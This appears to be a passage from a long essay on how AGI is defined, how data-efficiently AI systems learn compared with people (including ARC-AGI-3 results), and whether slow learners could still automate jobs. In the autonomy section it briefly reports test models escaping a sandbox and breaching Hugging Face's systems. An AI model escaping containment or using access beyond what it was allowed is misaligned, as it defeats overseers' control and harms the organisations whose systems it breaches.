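"Skilled adults" are people who already have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared only with people fluent and literate in English. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. The language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, so the paper rated them Emerging AGI.

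Morris and colleagues think most earlier definitions of AGI correspond roughly to the Competent level, but they place the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at Exceptional. On their reading, a system could be better than half of all skilled workers at most cognitive tasks, which would be enough to change society quickly, and still fall well short of the charter's definition.

The grid settles some of the charter's ambiguities. Physical work is optional, ability counts rather than employment, and the percentiles fix which humans a system must outperform. The grid doesn't settle which tasks to include or how many of them a system must pass. "Levels of AGI" suggests that the proportion will be very high but below 100%, and it proposes no benchmark. The problem in the three-row economy above therefore recurs, with a list of cognitive tasks in place of a list of jobs.

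The grid's two columns, narrow and general, are also crude, because a system can be more or less general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raise this objection in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), as reported in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure AI agents. They propose five degrees of generality, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. This would help classify a system that does all desk work and nothing else, which is neither narrow in any ordinary sense nor as general as a person.

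### Autonomy and its risks

The charter makes autonomy part of its definition of AGI, but Morris and colleagues measure it on a separate scale. For each level of autonomy, the table lists the ability they thought would probably make it practical and examples of the risks that level would introduce.

| Autonomy level | Division of labor | Ability probably needed | Example risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
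| 0: No AI | A person does everything | None | Those that already exist |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when someone asks | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Excessive trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI share the work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating AI as a person, rapid social change |
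| 4: Expert | AI leads and a person gives guidance | Expert AGI | Mass job loss, widespread loss of purpose |
| 5: Agent | AI works alone | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people decide how much to grant, and "Levels of AGI" stresses that they need not grant the maximum. A hospital could use an Exceptional AGI only as a consultant. Under the charter definition, that restriction might disqualify the system as AGI, even though its abilities would be the same.

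This separation is useful for thinking about risk, because harm depends both on what a system can do and on how freely it can act. The table's pairings fit later practice less well, since developers let models act alone before anyone had shown that a model outperformed 99% of skilled adults. Fried mentions OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The table associates misalignment with systems near the top of the performance scale, but the incident shows that autonomous systems can cause this kind of trouble before anyone has established that they perform at that level.

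Morris and colleagues also connected performance to risk. Below the Expert level, they expected most harm to come from people misusing AI. At the Expert level they expected widespread job losses, and at the two highest levels they expected most of the extreme dangers. They recognized that skills could arrive in a dangerous order, such as strong chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. A general rating could hide this combination because it reflects performance on most tasks, while a chemical attack requires only a few.

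### Learning as one of the tasks

The DeepMind definition is partly a hybrid because it requires the ability to learn new skills. Morris and colleagues cite Chollet for this requirement and give a reason close to his, which is that developers cannot prepare a system in advance for every possible use. They list learning among the "key prerequisites" for generality and expect that a system able to learn new skills may move up the levels faster.

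They treat learning as another task on which to compare a system with people. This avoids contradicting their first principle, even though learning is a process. For example, one could give a person and a system the rules of an unfamiliar filing scheme, let both practice on 20 documents, and compare their work on the next 100, regardless of how the system learned the scheme.

Such a test would measure learning efficiency on the new task, because both have had the same 20 documents. It would not count the trillions of words in the system's training, which Chollet's formula counts against the system as priors or as experience. A pretrained model could do very well on the DeepMind requirement and still score poorly on skill-acquisition efficiency.

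The 2023 paper left open whether a system must pass the learning tasks or may fail them as long as it passes most others, and how much the requirement matters depends on the answer. The imagined office system needs a huge set of examples for any new line of business, so it isn't even a Competent AGI if learning is compulsory, but it could be an Expert one if learning is one task among hundreds.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper co-written by Morris, comes close to making learning a requirement for AGI. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (including planning and resisting impulses), problem solving and social cognition. According to the paper, a system that lags behind people in any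 one of these cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

Under this procedure, researchers first give the system a wide range of tasks that it hasn't seen before. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions, examples and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they plot the percentage of people whom the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile with ten values, so a very high score in reasoning can't make up for a low one in learning. In one respect, the comparison is easier for the system than under the 2023 grid, which compared systems with people who had the relevant skill. A system that translates Hungarian is now compared with adults in general, few of whom know any Hungarian.

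Nobody could yet draw a complete profile when the paper appeared. It found large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in a blog post also called *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public contest to build evaluations. The paper describes tests of real workflows, rather than these profiles, as the way to predict economic effects, and says that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in actual work. So the company that had put learning into its definition of AGI doesn't offer that definition as a forecast of AI's economic effects.

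### Surveys, transformative AI and psychometrics

Surveys of AI researchers have used stricter wording than the charter. Aguilera Briones cites one that asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. For "full automation of labor", which concerns whole occupations instead of tasks, the forecast was a 50% chance by 2116.

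Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap between the forecasts must therefore come largely from how the questions led people to think. The forecasts predate the past two years of progress, but they still show that a small change in the definition of work can shift a forecast by decades.

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than by a list of tasks. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy popularized the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term covers one very capable system or thousands of narrow ones, regardless of how they learn. But it can be applied with confidence only after the change has happened, and whether it applies depends on much besides the AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a general technology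 changes society only if it keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to inventions that build on it.

*A Definition of AGI*, the psychometric proposal led by Dan Hendrycks, is further removed from economics. It requires an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones, and gives each of ten components 10% of the total score. Its scores for 2025 models are now out of date, but they showed strength in areas that depend on knowledge and severe weakness in storing long-term memories, as Aguilera Briones summarizes.

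Equal weights suit a description of human abilities, but they are a poor guide to which jobs a system could do. A system that scored perfectly on nine components and zero on long-term memory storage would get 90% overall. It might excel at a job where every case comes with a complete file, but be useless in one that depends on remembering last month's customers.

### Why people concerned with impact chose performance

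The main reason to define AGI by the work it can do is that what a machine can do is much easier to measure than whether it can think, and matters more for judging its effects. Morris and colleagues make this argument in discussing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation. People who disagree about the nature of intelligence can still agree on whether a set of accounts balances. A performance definition also applies in the same way to a language model, a robot or some future design. Tests that give AI real professional tasks, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, are based on this reasoning, as are the thresholds for dangerous capabilities in laws and company policies.

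The efficiency school can first object that defining AGI by the work it can do changes the subject. Burnell and colleagues recount that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence* described AGI as able, among other things, to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was created. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human and would have "read far less than us". By that standard, today's models don't count as general. That may be the right use of the term, but an employer choosing between a person and a machine has no reason to care how much text the machine was trained on.

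Another reply is that a performance test measures what a system can do now, which may not predict what it can do later. Morris and colleagues partly concede this by requiring a general system to be able to learn. If one system can pick up a new procedure in an afternoon and another needs six months of retraining, their scores may be equal today but will diverge as soon as the work changes, so anyone who treats the score as permanent will overestimate the slow learner.

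For economic effects, a fairly simple remedy is to repeat the test every year on that year's jobs. If developers can retrain the slow-learning system in time, it will keep passing and employers will keep using it. If they can't, its score will fall because it learns too slowly. Repeated testing therefore captures as much of a system's adaptability as matters to the labor market, without measuring learning efficiency directly. It doesn't help with events that leave no time for another test, such as an attack that does its damage before the next results come in.

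## How efficiently do current AI systems learn, compared with people?

The imagined office system learns slowly both in training and on new tasks. Real systems still learn slowly in training, but since September 2026 the best of them have worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people typically need.

### Trillions of tokens against 200 million words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel calls the difference between a person's 200 million words and a frontier model's tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens "close to a million fold". That is true only near the top of his range. The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens, 500,000 at 100 trillion, and a million at 200 trillion. Meta reported about 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model, which makes the ratio 200,000. Because a token is often only part of a word, all these ratios should be about a quarter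 lower when both sides are counted in words.

The obvious remedy is a bigger network, since larger models learn more from each token. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, and Patel puts current frontier models at about 5 trillion weights. If a synapse does the work of one weight, perhaps models only need to grow. Patel answers with a formula from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, which fitted the prediction error of language models of many sizes:

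**error = floor + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28**

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. The floor is the error that any model would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. More weights shrink the size term, A / N^0.34, but don't change the data term.

When a model's computing budget is split optimally between size and data, the error from limited size is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the error from limited data. An infinitely large model has no error from limited size, so its error from limited data could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error. It would therefore need less data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. With the exponents from a later correction of the DeepMind fit, the factor is about 7.

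The result depends on Patel's assumption that the model started from the optimal division. Companies often train smaller models on much more data because small models are cheaper to run, and enlarging those models would reduce the data needed by more. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same formula implies that an infinitely large version would need about 1/55 as much data. But 15 trillion tokens is 75,000 times a person's 200 million words, so even that version would need over 1,000 times as much text as a person. Patel concludes that human learning follows a different curve. The formula describes only one way of training, though, and another method might have better exponents.

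### Is the comparison fair?

Many critics think the comparison is unfair because a network starts from random weights, while a person starts with a great deal already built in. Some treat evolution as the person's pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes (it is under 1 gigabyte at two bits per letter), while a frontier model takes up terabytes. He thinks evolution probably found good settings for learning, but that the learning itself happens within a lifetime.

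However, even a small genome could supply very useful priors, and priors greatly affect how fast people learn. In a 2018 experiment, Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple platform game and altered versions in which ladders, monsters and keys no longer looked like what they were. When the researchers masked the main visual cues all at once, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. People learn what ladders are for in childhood, so much of this knowledge comes from experience rather than genes, but either way players have it before they start the game and an untrained network doesn't.

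Patel's better reply is that, after pretraining, AI companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill they want to add, while an educated person doesn't need 100 teachers to learn one more programming language. This is good evidence about learning that changes a model's weights, but much weaker evidence about learning in the context window, where a model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading its manual once.

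Another objection is that children also see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that counting the senses would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would lower the ratio to between well under 100 and 10,000. Counting sensory data can even reverse the comparison. Researchers who recorded from guinea-pig eyes in 2006 estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. By age 12, that adds up to more than ten times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text, if each token carries about four bits.

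Raw bits seem a poor measure of experience, though. Most of what a child sees in the same kitchen every morning is repetition, which Chollet's definition of experience excludes. Patel also points out that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent, and that a deaf person who reads and signs takes in far fewer than 200 million words. So neither vision nor hearing can explain how efficiently people learn. Some rich contact with the world might still be necessary, since blind people have touch, hearing and movement. The comparison should also count the pictures and video that frontier models train on.

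The ratio also doesn't account for how much a model learns. A frontier model knows a good deal of law, organic chemistry and Hungarian, which is more than anyone learns from 200 million words. If its training amounted to the education of 1,000 different specialists, a ratio of 50,000 would fall to 50 per specialist. No one has measured how many people's learning a model holds, so this correction could be large or modest. It doesn't apply to the hundreds of experts per added skill, because their examples all teach one skill.

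People also have more control over what they learn from. A student who keeps making mistakes in subtraction can practice subtraction, whereas a model in pretraining gets text that people wrote, whether or not that text addresses its mistakes. Reinforcement learning is "on-policy", meaning that the model learns from its own attempts, so its growing share of training might eventually narrow the gap, although so far it requires a very large number of attempts.

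People also rehearse in their heads. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system for playing old Atari video games, does something similar by learning a model of each game and planning inside it. After about two hours of real play per game, it beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 games. It scored far below the reference on some games that require long exploration, including a detective game where it scored 100 and the human reference was about 70,000. The system uses more computation to reduce the real play it needs. Whether its imagined play should count as experience is debatable, because people's mental rehearsal takes up part of the same lifetime as their real experience.

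These objections make the raw ratio of 50,000 or more a bad estimate of how much better people are at learning, but a gap remains. If a known method could train a model on the equivalent of 18 years of reading, videos and virtual worlds, and the model could then learn to drive in 30 hours, carmakers would presumably use it in place of their fleets' billions of miles. They may not do so partly because a car's computer is too small for such a model; Tesla's current hardware has room for about 32 billion weights. But nobody has shown the method working on a larger computer either.

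### Learning from a thousand puzzles

Researchers can study training efficiency more directly by restricting the data and measuring how well a system performs. Chollet's puzzles are convenient for this. In the 2019 set, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle gives a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Language models did poorly on this set until OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% in December 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, the best contest entry solved 24% that year, and the best entry in 2026 solved 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

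Most high scorers started from a pretrained language model or used large numbers of computer-generated puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde instead trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, including the test puzzles with their answers hidden. After an hour and a half of training on one gaming graphics card, the network solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which ARC Prize honored in 2025, trains only on the puzzle it is solving and gets about 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in the 2026 contest.

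Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that solves puzzles without a neural network. It searches for the shortest set of rules that fits a puzzle's examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test with 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle.

So a system can solve abstract puzzles without training on vast amounts of internet text. But these systems do only this one kind of task, and their designers built some of the solution into them. For example, Case and Danger supplied pattern-matchers for basic concepts, which Chollet's formula would count as priors. Gains in general language training have been far smaller. In 2026 Lee and colleagues briefly trained a language model on computer-generated grid patterns before any text, and it then learned about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. That speedup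 is useful to developers but tiny compared with the gap between language models and people, which is a ratio in the tens of thousands.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

The best evidence on how efficiently AI systems learn a new task comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ARC Prize uses to measure action efficiency. ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026 with 135 games, most of them private. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't matter.

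To measure human performance, ARC Prize paid members of the public about $130 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. Around ten people tried a typical game, once each, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished it.

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games depends on that rule, and it doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all. On the 25 public games, for which ARC Prize published every attempt, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it, but only two of 14 solved one of the hardest.

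The score for a level depends on the number of moves:

**level score = (human moves / AI moves)²**

If a person needs 10 moves and the AI needs 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 1%. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the person gets 25%. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and beating the human figure earns a small bonus. To save money, ARC Prize stops the AI once it has used five times the human number of moves. A system that finished every level with 26% more moves than the human figure would score only about 63%, so the final score is not the percentage of games solved.

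ARC Prize first set the human figure for each level at the second-best player's number of moves. It later switched to the median among players who completed the level, because a single lucky run could set the standard under the old rule. This change and the bonus together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so they explain almost none of what followed.

### From below 1% to 99.9%

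In the launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, the best model scored 0.5%. Later figures come from ARC Prize's analyses, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and, for December, Faisal. All are for private games. The last column covers runs in which the developer's own software managed the model's memory.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Developer's memory management |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
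| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of the spring models' games and found that the models often noticed what a key did but failed to work out the rule behind it. They also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Frogger. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while mistakenly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level was less forgiving of that mistake, and the model never recovered.

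The harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves, caused part of the trouble. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material, a method called compaction. On the public games, which are easier than the private ones, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

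Chollet accepted such memory settings as fair, The Decoder reports, as long as every customer can use them and no one developed them for this test. He objects to a harness that contains knowledge of the benchmark. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went beyond memory settings, using a harness that had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan. Two Claude models together reached 99% on the public games. That figure is slightly inflated, because when the first model scored below 80 on a game, the second played it too and the better score counted. Still, models that did very poorly in the standard harness clearly had much of the ability the games require.

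ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September with two setups. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% with OpenAI's system, which preserved its hidden reasoning and used compaction. It developed a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and the planned sequence of moves. In a run with OpenAI's system at the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

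Both the model and the harness contributed to Astra's higher score. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) draws attention to the difference between the two results, but its title credits only the harness. Sol had similar memory management in July and scored 38.3% on easier games, and in the standard setup Astra scored eight times as high as Sol. The harness gave Astra no information about the games and only let it remember its own thinking, as the human players could. The standard setup is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the higher score seems a better guide to how Astra learns in normal use.

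### How much the Astra result establishes

Astra is good evidence that a system trained at great expense can learn a new, closed game from as little experience as a person needs. The human standard is, if anything, demanding, because the median excludes everyone who failed to complete the level. But ARC Prize paid its players for solving games within a time limit, not for using fewer moves, so they had good reason to try moves just to see what happened, while the model can think at length before each one. The 99.9% run also cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 in fees for each game a person attempted.

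The score also leaves out training. Astra may have very large priors, and the designers' ban on words and familiar symbols removes only some of them. Skills such as forming hypotheses, keeping notes and planning are also priors, and a model can practice all three extensively in mathematics and programming.

It is also hard to know how new the games were to Astra. ARC Prize made the private games unlike the public ones and kept them from developers. But outsiders can't check Astra's training data for similar games, and ARC Prize suspects that models were trained on material resembling its two earlier tests. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed that Astra builds symbolic models of its surroundings, but he thinks the key question is how robust that ability is, which nobody yet knows.

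The games are also deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and a player can learn a rule from one observation. A salesperson who loses one customer after raising a price learns much less, because the customer might have left anyway. The games also have fixed goals, though the player has to discover them. Good results on these games are therefore weak evidence that a system can learn from noisy feedback or do jobs in which people disagree about the goal.

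Whether in-context learning counts as acquiring a skill is disputed, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it still held that view in September, mainly because the test is so narrow. It also expects an AGI to be able to solve the games in the standard setup, where Astra fell well short.

The later results haven't removed either objection. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that the newer Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, while users complained of faults elsewhere. No model in the December results matched that score in the standard setup. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will test whether a system can come up with new ideas, as well as how quickly it can work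 out rules that somebody else wrote.

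## Could a data-hungry system still do most jobs?

In June 2024, when language models still did badly on Chollet's puzzles, Dwarkesh Patel asked him how soon a boss would notice that a new programmer was really a language model (*Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*). Chollet answered, "Probably on the first day," reasoning that everyone's day is full of things they haven't prepared for.

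Patel then described a world in which companies record every remote worker's screen and train a model on the recordings. The model takes over the work, the workers become unemployed, and the output is worth trillions of dollars. Patel asked whether that would still be memorization. Chollet didn't dispute the scenario. He said that with memorization "you can automate almost anything as long as it's a static distribution", and that this could potentially automate many jobs. But he said "automation is not the same as intelligence", and that people need intelligence when they face change, novelty or uncertainty.

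Patel had already asked "what good is intelligence" if brute force can do everything that supposedly requires it. Chollet compared intelligence to finding a route across the map in a strategy game. A player could memorize every route if the map were complete and never changed, but real players see only part of it, and the parts they have explored may have changed since.

### How much of ordinary work is new?

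Both men accept that a system with little intelligence, in Chollet's sense, could do a job that stayed the same. They disagree about how much of ordinary work is novel.

Chollet's first example of novelty was the interview itself, since Patel had never been in that room or interviewed him before. But a situation that is new to a worker may closely resemble examples in a model's training data. The internet has an enormous number of interviews, including many with AI researchers. For automation, novelty should be measured against the training data, which covers far more than any one person's experience.

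His second example was better. A self-driving car trained in the San Francisco Bay Area would fail in London, where people drive on the left. That is a real failure to generalize, but the developer can collect data in London, retrain the system, and use it in all its cars there. London's taxi drivers would then face competition even though the cars never became adaptable.

Chollet also predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years, not fewer. Patel was on the other side of the argument in 2024, but in *The data black hole at the center of AI* he also bets that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, because AI makes engineers more useful. If so, we can't infer from the number of engineers how much of their work is novel. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, point out that compilers already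 write nearly all machine code, the low-level instructions that computers run, without having eliminated programmers. Employment in the profession grew over the 25 years to 2025 even as programmers needed to write much less code for a given feature.

Even if every job involves some novelty, some jobs can still be lost. Suppose ten clerks each spend a tenth of their time on new cases that a system can't handle. If the employer can separate those cases from the rest, one clerk can do them all and the other nine positions disappear. If the new cases look like ordinary ones until something goes wrong, somebody has to check everything, and the employer saves much less. So the effect on employment depends on how common the new cases are and how easily people or the system can recognize them.

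### Learn once, deploy many

Patel imagines a person with a learning disability who has to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that training, because the person would reach retirement age early in the course and, even after finishing it, could work on only one project at a time. A model that learns just as badly can still be a good investment because its developers can copy it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, called this "learn once deploy many" in a reply to one of Patel's essays for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025).

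Suppose a person needs 2,000 hours of experience to learn a job, about one working year, and a system needs 1,000 times as much, or two million hours. The system only has to learn the job once for all its copies, whereas each person has to learn it separately.

| Similar positions | System's learning per position | Person's learning per position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | 2 hours | 2,000 hours |
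| 1,000 | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| 100 | 20,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

In general, if a person needs h hours, the system needs r times as many and there are N similar positions, the system's learning comes to r × h / N hours per position. This is less than h whenever

**N > r**

The system needs less total experience than human workers when the number of similar positions exceeds its inefficiency ratio. The length of training cancels out, so this holds for a job that takes a week to learn and for one that takes ten years.

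Even very inefficient systems can pass this test for common jobs. The United States has more than a million accountants, so a system that needed 50,000 times as much experience as one person would still need less than all of them combined. Pretraining is even easier to justify, because every occupation can share it. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, 10 trillion words would take 5 billion hours to read or hear, but that is only five hours per person if a billion people use the model.

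The rule leaves out cost, which can change the result in either direction. An hour of a person's training costs about an hour's wages. An hour of the system's experience may cost almost nothing if it is a recording of work that someone was doing anyway, or far more if one expert has to write the example and another has to check it. The break-even point in the example falls from 1,000 positions to 10 if the system's hours cost a hundredth as much as the person's, and rises to 10,000 if they cost ten times as much. Staff turnover also favors the system, because each replacement has to learn the job.

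The ratio also varies across parts of a job. GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people typically need, so the ratio may be close to 1 for whatever a model can learn from its context window. The calculation matters most for skills that developers can add only by further training.

### A job that changes every year

Now suppose that a tenth of the job changes each January. A person needs 200 hours, or five weeks, to learn the new part, and the system needs 200,000. The system's relearning comes to 12 minutes per position per year if it fills a million positions, and 2,000 hours if it fills 100. The break-even point is still 1,000 positions, because the person and the system both relearn the same fraction of the job.

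But change also limits the time the system has to learn. Suppose its only source of experience is recordings of staff doing the new work. A million people would produce the 200,000 hours it needs in the first 12 minutes. A thousand would take five weeks, so the system would be ready just when they were. A hundred would need a whole working year, even if they did nothing else, and the next change would have arrived by then, so the system would never catch up.

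Whether retraining can keep up with change therefore depends partly on how many people do the job. A tax reform that affects a million accountants is a big change, but retraining can handle it because so many people have to deal with it at once. Work in a small laboratory that changes its procedures every month is much harder to automate, even though each change is minor.

### Where slow learning still matters

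If only 300 people in the world do a job, there may never be enough examples to train a system with a ratio of 1,000. But even rare jobs contain a lot of common work, such as writing letters, ordering supplies and preparing accounts. The number of available examples therefore depends on how many people do similar tasks, whatever their job titles.

Knowledge specific to one firm is a bigger obstacle because nearly every job requires some. A new employee has to learn whose approval matters, which customer always pays late and why the old database must stay switched on. For such knowledge, N is the number of positions in the firm, or even in one office. Patel's essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) observes that products that keep learning after release have so far learned the same thing for everybody. His example is Cursor Tab, a programming tool that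 predicts which edits users will accept. It learns from more than 400 million requests a day, which no single firm could supply.

Fast change can be a problem even in simple jobs. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) describes a real coffee shop in Stockholm that AI agents now run, where new menu items and unfamiliar requests accumulate. Agents that can't adapt therefore run the shop less well over time.

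Slow feedback is a separate problem, which Patel calls a lack of "grindability". A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same broken program and reward the copies that repair it, but nobody can run the same court case a thousand times to find out which argument won it. Building a company or winning an election may take months or years, and by then the circumstances have changed. Having many similar jobs to learn from helps only in part. A million lawsuits provide a lot of experience, but no two are alike, and it is hard to tell which of a lawyer's decisions mattered. Patel concludes that in such work a system needs to learn efficiently to become good at all.

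Data for physical work is scarce. Patel says a person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended tasks. Robots could share what they learn, as office systems do, but there is no internet full of robot experience to start from, and a robot in the real world needs an hour to collect an hour of it. This shortage affects many jobs that sound intellectual. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, the research group Epoch AI reviews 14 of medical scientists' tasks and judges that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six. Most of the others need skills such as handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples. Epoch AI still expects most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary work, partly because the economy spends about 20 times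 as much on labor in general as on research labor.

### Recorded work and practice environments

Developers can make up for slow learning in several ways. The simplest is to record people at work, as in Patel's scenario. This requires employees to help replace themselves, but cooperating may still be rational for each of them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use the term "Codifier's Curse" for this situation, in which senior professionals profit from turning their expertise into data that trains their replacements.

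Recordings also leave out much of what matters in a job. A screen recording might show that an accountant delayed a payment, but not that she did it because the supplier had twice sent the wrong goods. The blogger willdepue argues that the speed of automation will depend directly on how fast we can collect data about the economy. One reader replied that companies trying to adopt Claude can hardly describe their own workflows.

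A more ambitious approach is to have models practice jobs in simulation. Mechanize, a startup that Erdil and colleagues founded, builds artificial workplaces where models carry out assignments and receive grades, which AI companies use as rewards in reinforcement learning. Mechanize's stated goal is to automate the entire economy, starting with software engineering. Erdil and colleagues agree with the efficiency school that today's learning algorithms are much less efficient than the brain, but they conclude that the problem is a shortage of data. They suggest that nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the digital text that existed in 1980, however much computing power they had, and they think the data for automating software engineering was similarly inadequate in 2025.

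Their program has three stages. A model first trains on recordings of professionals, so that it succeeds often enough for its successes to be rewarded. It then practices in simulated workplaces that increasingly include the complications of real jobs. If the simulations are rich and varied enough, they expect the model to reach the third stage, where it can learn from its own successes and failures in real work. This stage is the most speculative, because it depends on a large amount of inefficient practice producing an efficient learner. The ARC-AGI-3 results are some evidence that this can happen, at least in small, closed games.

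Mechanize sells practice environments, so it has a commercial reason to describe the problem as a shortage of them. But its founders acknowledge that the work is hard to grade. A test can check whether a program runs, but it is much harder to check whether the code will be easy to maintain, or whether the model correctly interpreted the request of a customer who didn't quite know what he wanted. They therefore think software engineering may be among the first office jobs to change but among the last to disappear completely.

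Ordinary software is also difficult to copy for models to practice on. Patel thinks models have been slow to learn to use computers partly because Amazon would block a thousand agents practicing on its real checkout page. Developers have to build imitations of Amazon, Slack and Gmail instead, which takes a lot of labor. Models that are better at programming should reduce that labor. Mechanize reports that AI already helps create the company's practice tasks.

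### Putting the job into the context window

Developers may not need to train a model on each firm's data. If the model can learn quickly from its context window, an employer could put the firm's manuals, old correspondence and corrections there. Patel opens his June 2026 essay with this argument, suggesting that if an employee needs six months to become useful, the window could hold those six months of experience.

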